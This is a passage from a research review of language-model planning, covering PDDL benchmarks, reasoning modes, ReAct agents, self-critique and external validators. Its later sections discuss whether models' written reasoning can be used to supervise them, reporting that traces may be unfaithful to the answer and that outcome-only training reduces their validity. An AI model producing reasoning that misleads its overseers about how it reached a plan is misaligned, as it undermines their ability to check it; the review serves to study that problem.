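Gemini won in four domains and lost in four. Its largest leads came in two domains with repetitive plans: Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and Spanner, which involves collecting tools and tightening nuts. The domain totals imply that Gemini solved at least 45 problems that Scorpion Maidu failed, and Scorpion Maidu solved at least 34 that Gemini failed. A different choice of domains could easily reverse the order. Using the best of the three planning programs for each domain would have solved 253 problems. Still, no language model could have come close to any of these programs two years earlier.

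The programs also used far less computation. They typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

The models found some plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a lift-scheduling domain. To have a 50% chance of completing a 200-step plan, a model can average no more than about one uncorrected error per 290 steps. GPT-4's failures on plans of a few dozen steps suggest it was much less reliable.

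Random names still lowered every nonzero score, though by much less in the newest models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. In its reasoning, Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them. But it solved seven fewer problems in total across those four domains, and also seven fewer across the four it never named. A model can recognise a domain without naming it, but these results give no sign that recognition explains Gemini's success.

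### A direct prompt for a reasoning model

Corrêa and colleagues' prompt contained the problem in PDDL, a short list of common mistakes, and two solved problems from other domains, Gripper and Logistics. The solutions showed only the plans, and the prompt told the model to provide only the plan. The models therefore reached these scores with direct prompting, without being asked to write out their reasoning.

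The prompt also makes the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 harder to interpret. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did much better because it was trained to reason. That is likely, but GPT-4.1 does no separate reasoning before it answers, and the prompt discouraged it from writing any. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it might have solved more than 20 problems.

The models did well even though the exemplars came from the wrong domains. The PDDL rules list every available action, so the models did not have to learn the commands from the exemplars. In the ReAct tests, exemplars of the wrong type had reduced success in ALFWorld almost to zero. The difference between the two results fits the explanation that missing commands caused much of the drop in ALFWorld.

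In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose the universal procedure that Stechly and colleagues had shown GPT-4 in a prompt. A model gains little from an example of a procedure it already knows and can carry out for hundreds of steps.

### Shortest plans, and when they are easy to find

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. *On the Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) had found that o1-preview often included redundant actions in its plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, could find the shortest plans in Blocksworld. The prompt contained the PDDL rules and one solved problem, and asked for only the plan.

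In their main series, called Harvest, the model has to build one tower out of goal blocks that start in separate towers of five to eight blocks. The number of goal blocks rises from 4 to 220. For a set *T* of goal blocks, the length of the shortest plan is

*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1),

where the sum runs over the goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b*. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions. The bottom goal block stays where it is, and each of the others takes two actions to stack. With three goal blocks that have two, none and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

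Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for Harvest problems with more than 100 goal blocks, which typically need about 750 actions. Tracking the blocks accurately over that many actions is impressive, especially since the prompt lists the facts about the towers in scrambled order. But the result does not show that the model can solve the hard part of optimal planning, because Harvest has none of the deadlocks that make shortest Blocksworld plans difficult to find. Clearing all the goal blocks and then stacking them in order always gives a shortest plan.

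Bohnet and colleagues made the problems harder by putting two goal blocks in each tower, so that uncovering one can mean moving the other. The model still produced valid plans about 58% of the time, the same as in ordinary Harvest. But it found optimal plans for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were usually 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model was evidently better at reaching the goal than at avoiding extra moves.

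Bohnet and colleagues' results for ordinary Harvest are not entirely consistent. They write that the model either finds an optimal plan or fails completely, but they also report that it solved 58% of the problems and only 21% optimally, which would make nearly two thirds of its valid plans longer than necessary. The discrepancy might arise because a few extra actions would be hard to see on a chart of plans with hundreds of them.

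They also compared Gemini with two general planning programs. A\* with the LM-Cut heuristic, which guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. LAMA, which accepts longer plans, started to fail or produce increasingly wasteful plans at about 25 goal blocks. These comparisons show that general search performs poorly on large problems when time is short, not that the problems are hard for every program. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, and specialised Blocksworld programs like Slaney and Thiebaux's handle far larger problems.

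To see whether the familiar domain helped, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph. Gemini still found optimal solutions, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. When it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. Trying many alternative plans would probably take more tokens per action as the problems grew. Gemini seems to have used its long reasoning here mainly to track the blocks, with little search.

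### Turning reasoning on and off

Testing one model with its reasoning mode on and off is better than comparing old models with new ones, which cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for open models on ACPBench Hard, a set of eight types of question about planning problems. The model might have to list every possible action, give the state after an action, find the first impossible step in a plan, or name a fact that can never become true. A program checks the answers.

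On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with reasoning off and 62.0% with it on, a gain of 114 correct answers. This gain is the combined effect of turning reasoning on and three other changes: exemplars that contained worked reasoning, different sampling settings, and an extra turn for the model to extract its final answer.

The researchers then looked for the abilities behind the scores, using a statistical method from educational testing. In the version that fitted best, the probability of a correct answer is

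*P* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂),

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ turns a difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 50% chance on one factor can't exceed 50% overall.

Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning from structural enumeration. Operational reasoning, which means working out whether an action is possible and what it changes, improved with larger models and with reasoning switched on. Structural enumeration, which means working out which facts and actions can ever be reached, stayed roughly flat. However, the models scored close to zero on the questions that required the most structural enumeration, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

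In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B was much better at using the result of a search than at organising the search. On questions about reachable facts, it scored 56.9% with ordinary reasoning. It scored 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of those facts, but only 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list. An incomplete list was worse than no list.

A version of Reflexion did improve the second ability, however. It raised the score on reachable facts to 63.1%. On landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every valid plan, the score rose from 53.8% to 65.4%. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts.

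On *ACPBench*, an earlier version of the same test, o1 had already shown a similar unevenness. It did much better than ordinary models on multiple-choice questions about planning but no better on yes-or-no questions (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025).

### When "off" does not mean no reasoning

Models often write out reasoning even with their reasoning mode off, although comparisons of this kind assume that they answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They tested 29 open models on mathematics and logic and asked for only the final answer. On school arithmetic, 43% of the answers were still longer than 16 tokens, and a judge found a reasoning step in 63% of a sample of those long answers.

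They compared these requested answers with forced ones, for which they wrote the first words of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. When Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, had its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. The 16.0-point gain shows that written reasoning helps a lot. The gain over requested answers was small because the model was already doing much of that reasoning without the prompt.

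This also affects how to read the older planning studies. Ariel and colleagues found that five exemplars containing only answers almost stopped spontaneous reasoning in arithmetic, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Few-shot studies that used such exemplars for direct prompting, like Wei and colleagues' robot test, probably made a fairly clean comparison. In zero-shot studies, the model may have reasoned in both conditions, which would make the gain from chain-of-thought prompting look smaller. Nobody has measured how often models reason spontaneously when asked for a plan. This is also harder to prevent than in arithmetic, because a 16-token limit would cut off the plan too.

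### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues also compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same or closely related models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily harder: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, a version of Blocksworld, and River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both versions failed completely on the hardest.

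As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far reasoning can scale. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) still cites the study as a caution against relying on final accuracy alone.

Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), makes two main objections. One is that the models had to write out every move, and the solution to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle exceeds their output limit. A puzzle with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move would be about 330,000 tokens, roughly five times the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they provided one.

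The objection is right about the largest puzzles, but the models began to fail on much smaller ones. A ten-disc solution would take about 10,000 tokens at the same rate, well within the limit. Occasional errors could explain those failures, since an average of one uncorrected error in about 1,500 moves would make half the ten-disc attempts fail. Having the model write a program avoids this problem, but it tests whether the model knows the algorithm, not whether it can carry it out.

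Lawsen's other objection concerns River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. This is a plain error in the test, and those results don't measure the models' ability to solve the puzzle. The researchers also missed a chance to check whether the models noticed that the puzzles were impossible.

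*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated parts of the study. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models handled more than 100 pairs. In Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages, so the output limit does not account for all the failures. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, though in an easier domain, which shows that the point of collapse is not a fixed limit on reasoning models.

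### What a prompt can still add

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the instruction to "think step by step" on 198 difficult science questions, asking each one 25 times. The instruction raised the scores of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 3. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. Models not trained to reason gained more on average, but they sometimes got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the instruction. The questions did not involve planning, so these results may not apply to it.

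Asking a model to reason can also interfere with the format of its answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested a prompt that asked for reasoning on spatial problems at six levels. On one level, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. On the top level, most open models lost 14 to 27 points. On that level, 11 of the 13 models gave far fewer answers in the required JSON format, perhaps because the reasoning used up the tokens available for the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 also lost points for a similar reason when it chose tools for disaster planning.

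More specific advice about how to reason has had mixed effects. Huang and colleagues replaced their general prompt with one that told the models to consider landmarks, reachable facts and the overall path. On the questions that depend on these, most Qwen models improved, but all three Gemma 4 models did worse. The smaller Granite model gained 7.2 points and the larger one lost 2.3.

A prompt can make a large difference when it supplies something the model lacks, as Borro and colleagues' handwritten strategy did for o1-mini in Blocksworld. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, found a comparable effect when models revised their own plans for using software tools. The open model InternVL3.5-241B improved from 22.0% to 28.7% correct with a general request to revise, and to 51.3% when the prompt also listed the kinds of error to look for. Another language model graded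 these plans using the same list of errors, so part of the gain may have come from showing the model the grading criteria.

The same revision prompts were less useful when a model only had to choose its next few actions. Given the list of errors, InternVL3.5-241B's score on such tasks fell from 79.3% to 72.0%. Sun and colleagues found that extra reflection could lead models to replace a good action with a worse one.

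### Thoughts as a tool

ReAct's thoughts have reappeared as a software feature. In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool for its Claude models. The developer adds it to the list of actions an agent can take, alongside actions like looking up a booking. When the agent calls the tool, it writes a thought, and nothing else happens. Thoughts work almost exactly the same way in ReAct's version of ALFWorld, except that the agent there needs exemplars to learn the format.

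Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers while following a company's rules. On the airline tasks, the tool combined with a prompt giving examples of how to reason about the rules raised the average success rate from 37.0% to 57.0%. With the tool alone, the rate was about 40%, close to the 41% with the model's built-in reasoning mode, so most of the improvement seems to have depended on the examples. On the retail tasks, which have simpler rules, the tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without any special prompt. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, it added 1.6 percentage points on average.

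At that time, Claude's reasoning mode worked mainly before the agent's first action, while the tool let it stop and think after reading a result. Anthropic has since improved that mode, and in December 2025 it updated its advice to recommend built-in reasoning over the tool in most cases.

Writing a plan before acting still seems to help a little. Sun and colleagues compared agents that acted immediately with agents that first wrote a complete plan, testing three models on 200 tasks from each of two test beds.

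| Model | ToolSandbox: act at once | ToolSandbox: plan first | τ²-bench: act at once | τ²-bench: plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The ToolSandbox score measures how closely the agent's actions match a reference, and the τ²-bench score is the average reward. The plan improved five of the six results, but only Qwen's gain on τ²-bench was large. The scores rose further when Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plan and the agent revised it before acting. This further gain depends on a stronger model, so it doesn't show what an agent can achieve by planning alone.

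### ReAct as the baseline for current agents

Agents still commonly repeat ReAct's cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result. Researchers now tend to treat it as a starting point and test additions to it. In *DeReAct* (2026), Vohra, Chen and colleagues add two modules. One can reject an action before the agent takes it. The other keeps a summary of what the environment has confirmed and can reject a final answer that the summary does not support.

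They tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, and on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt.

| Model | GAIA: ReAct | GAIA: with both checks | SWE-bench Verified: ReAct | SWE-bench Verified: with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
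| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The checks helped the weakest model by about 7 points and made no clear difference to the strongest. Changing the model mattered much more: Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop scored over 20 points higher on each test than Qwen3-Coder did with both checks. The checks may still be useful where an unsupported answer would cause serious problems, since Opus with ReAct sometimes got the right answer by guessing.

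Vohra and colleagues had no Act-only condition, so the success of these loops doesn't show that ReAct's written thoughts help. Such a condition would also be less informative now than in 2022, because a reasoning model can reason before every action whatever the exemplars contain, whereas PaLM-540B stopped writing thoughts when they were deleted from the exemplars. Repeating the original experiment would require switching the model's reasoning off, which Ariel and colleagues report is no longer possible with the flagship models of three leading developers.

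## Can the written steps be used to check a plan?

Besides raising scores, written steps might let a person see what an agent is about to do and intervene. Yao and colleagues present this as an advantage of ReAct. They expect that people can easily inspect an agent's thoughts, check them against the facts, and correct the agent by editing a thought while it is working.

In the ReAct paper's example, an agent that had failed an ALFWorld game completed it after a person edited two of its thoughts. Solving the game by hand would have meant typing dozens of commands. With an Act-only agent, a person could replace a command, but that might not change the commands that follow.

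This example is a single game in which the agent had already failed once, so the person could know where to look. Someone supervising an agent as it works would first have to notice that a sentence was false. Yao and colleagues leave a systematic study to future work.

### Truth, consistency and cause

Written steps can mislead a reader in three ways:

- A step may be false. The model writes that the blue block is clear when the red one is on top of it.
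- The plan may not follow from the steps. The model writes that it must put down the red block, then tries to pick up the blue one with the red one still in its hand.
- The steps may not have produced the plan. The model might have written the same plan after quite different steps, or after none.

A reader can check a written step against the state to see whether it is true, and against the plan to see whether the two are consistent. Reading the steps is not enough to tell what caused the plan, so a researcher has to change them and see whether the plan changes too.

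A correct answer does not show that the steps were true. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct HotpotQA answers from each method and found invented facts or reasoning in 14% of the chain-of-thought answers and 6% of the ReAct answers.

### Invalid actions after thoughts

In ALFWorld, Bhambri and colleagues measured how often an agent's next action after a thought was invalid. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 90% for Claude Haiku. They conclude that the models cannot put their thoughts into practice.

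The numbers support a narrower conclusion, that a thought was a poor guide to whether the next command would work. An agent might have a sensible thought and then word the command in a way the game rejects. It might also wrongly think it is holding an apple and then try to put the apple down, which is consistent with the thought but fails. The count does not separate these cases from those where the agent did not act on a good thought. Bhambri and colleagues also do not report how often actions were invalid when they did not come right after a thought, so the thoughts may not have made invalid actions any more likely.

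They read the thoughts and found that a typical one listed every possible location as a place to visit next. Such a thought is rarely false, but a supervisor can learn little from it about where the agent will go.

Replacing an agent's thoughts is a better test of whether they cause its actions. Several models did about as well with empty placebo thoughts as with ReAct's own. But small reasoning models often moved a locked file when given reasoning written for an unlocked one. Thoughts can therefore change what an agent does, which thought editing depends on, but they do not always.

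### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that steps can be useful without being meaningful. In *Beyond Semantics*, they trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random weights, so they had never seen ordinary text.

The written steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest value of

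*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the distance travelled from the start to cell *n* and *h*(*n*) estimates the distance left to the goal. Here, *h* is the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal if there were no walls. The trace has a "create" line for each cell that A\* adds to the list and a "close" line for each cell that it explores. Every line gives the cell's position and both distances.

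Because A\* has exact rules, a program can replay a trace and find any mistake, such as entering a wall or exploring a cell not on the list. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes that researchers cannot easily check the reasoning of general models this way.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only the solutions, and another on the same mazes with the correct A\* trace before each solution. They trained a third model with the traces shuffled, so that each maze had the correct solution but a trace from an unrelated maze. The training mazes had no loops. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind for which each model found a valid path.

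| Training data | Same kind of maze | Loop-free, Kruskal's algorithm | Loop-free, depth-first algorithm | Cave-like, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, and both worked far better than no traces. None of the third model's traces was valid. The model wrote a search that looked orderly but did not fit the maze in its prompt, then usually gave a correct path through that maze.

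The difference was even larger for a second set of models, trained on mazes with loops. On new mazes of the same kind, the model with correct traces solved 56.2% and the model with swapped traces solved 89.1%.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them brought it back to the original level or above. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. The extra tokens may also let the model do computation that the words do not describe. Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots, but they only prompted their model with the dots and did not train it to use them.

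### Correct paths with faulty traces

On familiar mazes, the model trained on correct traces usually wrote valid ones, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. Traces and paths therefore agreed much more closely than the paper suggests when it describes a pronounced lack of correlation.

The agreement between traces and paths weakened on longer problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 mazes whose A\* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On 500 mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a valid path for 81 (16.2%), and only 51.8% of those paths had valid traces.

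A trace counts as faulty if it contains even one mistake. At five tokens per line, these traces contain at least 800 operations. A model that made a mistake about once in 1,300 operations would therefore produce faulty traces nearly half the time, even though almost every line would be correct.

A valid trace does guarantee a valid path, because the checking program also requires the path to match the search. A supervisor who rejected every path with a faulty trace would therefore have accepted no invalid paths, but would have discarded nearly half of the correct ones on the hardest mazes.

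Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on looped mazes with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on loop-free mazes with correct traces became more accurate, and its trace validity hardly changed. The model trained on loop-free mazes with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid traces. These are the study's most relevant results for large reasoning models, whose training also commonly rewards the final answer regardless of what the steps contain.

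Results from small models like these show that useful written steps do not necessarily describe how a model works, but they cannot show that a large model's steps are meaningless. A large model has learned from text in which the words before a conclusion usually relate to it, and developers do not normally train it on problems paired with reasoning about different ones. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that steps do not have to be interpretable. They also report largely similar results after further training of Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary language, so the effect does not depend on starting from random weights.

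### Evidence that reasoning simulates the plan

Bohnet and colleagues' study of shortest Blocksworld plans gives a more favourable picture of a large model. In one problem, Gemini 3 Pro was given 50 blocks in six towers and had to put block 3 on block 16.

A summary of the model's reasoning lists the seven blocks above block 3, from top to bottom, and then the three above block 16, and both lists match the initial state. The summary then describes moving these ten blocks to the table, picking up block 3 and stacking it on block 16. That takes 22 actions, the fewest possible. A reader can confirm that the steps are true and that the plan follows from them.

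It is harder to establish whether the written steps produced the plan. Bohnet and colleagues cite the steady number of reasoning tokens per action as evidence that they did, but a rate that is steady on one type of problem may not be on another. In the maze experiments, the rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A\* trace was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind. However, Gemini also solved many of the problems in their abstract graph form.

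Google's interface shows only summaries of the reasoning, so the text a reader checks is not the text the model used. Bohnet and colleagues accept that the model may be repeating a pattern instead of tracking the state. They also leave open whether it partly relies on an internal map of the towers, because settling that would require access to its activations. Their evidence makes simulation likely in Blocksworld, but they did not alter the reasoning to see whether the plan changed, which would have been a stronger test.

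### A model that checks its own plan

Long reasoning is tedious for a person to check, so researchers have asked models to do it. A conventional program can check a plan much more easily than it can find one, but in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues doubt that the same is true of language models. They argue that if a model mainly recalls text similar to its training data, the difficulty of the computation is irrelevant, and the model will criticise well only if it has seen many examples of corrections.

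Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. The model wrote a plan, criticised it in a separate query, and tried again until it approved a plan or ran out of rounds. It solved 40% of the problems with a single attempt and 55% with self-criticism. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 4% with a single attempt and none with self-criticism.

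The errors explain the difference between the two domains. In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 wrong plans and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones. (The paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.8%, although these counts imply 82.4%.) In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans, so it then replaced almost any correct plan it found.

Repeated rounds also give wrong plans more chances to pass. If a critic approves 18.6% of wrong plans and its mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one of five wrong plans.

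Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results in December 2025, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 600 Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, and self-criticism raised its score from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote over five critiques each time raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached when a validator judged the plans instead.

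The critic's instructions accounted for much of the difference. In the full version, the critic receives the PDDL rules. For each action, it finds the preconditions, checks whether they hold, and writes out the resulting state, as a validator does. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the instructions and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Instructions for the critic | First plan | After ten rounds | Model calls per problem |
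|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, three steps, eight examples, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Rules, three steps, eight examples | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| Rules and three steps | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Three steps, no rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Only told to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Only told to verify the plan "as chain-of-thought" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

A general request for chain-of-thought checking added 1.4 points, while the three steps and the rules added almost 24. The process stops when the critic approves a plan, and the vaguest instruction led to the fewest calls. The critic given that instruction evidently approved many wrong plans early, which may explain the smaller gain.

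The two studies also used different models and prompts. Stechly and colleagues described the problems in English to GPT-4, while Bohnet and colleagues gave a newer model PDDL and 16 solved examples. Results depend on the model as well as the instructions. With the DeepMind method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5%, but GPT-4o rose only from 42.8% to 64.2%, a gain not much larger than GPT-4's 15 points. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

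These results weaken the claim that language models cannot check plans, but they don't show that self-criticism can replace a validator. The scores are close, at 89.3% with self-criticism and 91.5% with a validator, but the validator identifies the 8.5% of problems that remain unsolved. The model's most common mistake was still to approve a wrong plan, so most of its failures would look like solved problems to someone using the plans.

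The gap was also wider on some harder problems. In a difficult version of Mini-Grid, where a robot moves between rooms and collects keys, self-criticism raised the score from 39.7% to 43.5%, while a validator raised it to 52.3%.

### Returning a validator's errors to the model

Kambhampati and colleagues propose using programs outside the model to check plans. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the language model writes a candidate plan and these programs, called critics, test it. If a critic finds a fault, the framework adds the criticism to the prompt and the model writes another plan. The process ends when every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

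If a sound validator such as VAL accepts a plan, the plan is valid under the rules the validator was given, even if the model's reasoning was bad. But the model may never propose a valid plan.

Stechly and colleagues' experiment tested a simple version of this loop alongside self-criticism. All of these results are for GPT-4 on the same 100 Blocksworld problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
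| One attempt | 40 |
| Most common answer out of 15, no validator | 42 |
| GPT-4 criticises its own plans | 55 |
| Validator says only that the plan is wrong | 60 |
| Validator gives the first error | 87 |
| Validator gives all the errors | 83 |
| Same prompt up to 15 times, validator picks out a valid plan | 68 |
| Same prompt up to 25 times, validator picks out a valid plan | 72 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a sound validator, and that the detail of the feedback makes little difference. That fits their results on other tasks but not on Blocksworld. There, naming the first error solved 27 more problems than merely rejecting the plan, a difference far too large to be chance, and 19 more than asking the same question up to 15 times. In Mystery Blocksworld, detailed feedback did not help, and no method solved more than 14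 problems.

Repeated guessing also has limits. If GPT-4 had an independent 40% chance on every attempt, it would solve nearly all the problems within 15 tries. It solved 68, so it must have kept failing on the same problems.

The main objection to LLM-Modulo is that a validator needs a formal description of the domain, and a conventional planning program could use the same description to solve the problem. In Blocksworld, the language model is therefore unnecessary. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that the model can also help people write the rules, fill in an incomplete request, or translate a plan into the form a critic needs. The guarantee covers only what the critics check, which may not be every requirement. For example, a program can check the budget of a trip but not whether the traveller will enjoy it.

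External checking is still useful, although Corrêa and colleagues' results with newer models show that the title's claim that language models can't plan is outdated. Even a model that solves most competition problems produces some invalid plans, which a validator will catch.

This loop doesn't require anyone to read the model's reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues likewise recommend checking the solution or decision itself, instead of relying on written steps, where safety matters. But a validator checks a plan only against the rules and the goal it was given. A plan can satisfy both and still do something the user would object to, and then the reasoning may be the only warning, however imperfect.

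### Building the check into the steps

If the model writes its steps in a fixed format, a program can check them without waiting for a finished plan. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (2026), Kumar and Cohen use such checks to improve a prompt without changing the model's weights.

Their prompt describes subroutines without giving their code. One lists the possible actions in a state, another recommends an action, and another gives the resulting state. The model writes out what it predicts each subroutine would return, so its reasoning looks like the record of a running program. A simulator then finds the first action that breaks a rule. Later errors don't count, because the state is undefined after that action.

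The simulator supplies the correct output for that step, and the method adds it to the prompt as a short example. If the model tried to walk through a wall from cell (3, 4), the example would show that the only possible moves from there are north and south. After 60 training problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model writes a plan for each new problem with a single call and no validator.

Kumar and Cohen call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rules and "successful" if it also reaches the goal. This report calls these plans executable and valid, respectively. The table gives Kumar and Cohen's results with DeepSeek V3 on 100 new problems per domain. The grid problems have two rooms, and the Sokoban problems have one box to push. Each cell gives executable plans, then valid ones.

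| Method | 8×8 grid | Blocksworld, five blocks | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 16% / 0% | 10% / 10% | 1% / 0% |
| Complete solutions to similar problems | 21% / 9% | 32% / 32% | 36% / 15% |
| Self-Consistency, a vote over five answers | 59% / 45% | 31% / 31% | 2% / 1% |
| Self-Refine | 51% / 44% | 49% / 49% | 0% / 0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 33% / 12% | 50% / 40% | 0% / 0% |
| ReAct | 48% / 41% | 46% / 45% | 1% / 0% |
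| ReAct with a validator's feedback | 55% / 45% | 51% / 51% | 3% / 0% |
| Subroutine format, no corrections | 40% / 33% | 50% / 48% | 19% / 13% |
| Subroutine format, 60 training problems | 89% / 89% | 68% / 66% | 46% / 20% |

On the grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections raised the share of valid plans from 33% to 89%. With 20,000 characters of complete solutions, the share was only 9%. Most of a complete solution covers steps the model can already do, whereas each correction addresses a mistake the model has made. The grid problems vary only the start and goal, so some of the gain may come from corrections that record where the walls are. In Blocksworld, which has no walls, the gain was only 18 percentage points.

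The corrections do not have to be perfect. In a ten-by-ten maze, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced valid plans for 55% of problems when the corrections were accurate and 35% when half of them were randomly wrong. The rate was also 35% when another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections. A simulator located the errors in all three cases.

PDDL-Instruct, which Pulkit Verma and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on sequences of states and actions in which a validator has checked each transition. The feedback therefore applies to the written steps, unlike the reinforcement learning in the maze experiments, which rewarded only the result.

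A plan can follow every rule and still fail to reach the goal. In Kumar and Cohen's Sokoban tests, 46% of the plans made with the corrections broke no rules, but only 20% solved the puzzle. Pushing a box into a corner is a legal move that can make the goal unreachable, and a correction that lists the legal moves doesn't identify which ones do this. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn found a more severe form of the problem with State CoT, which made every plan in new domains executable but none valid.
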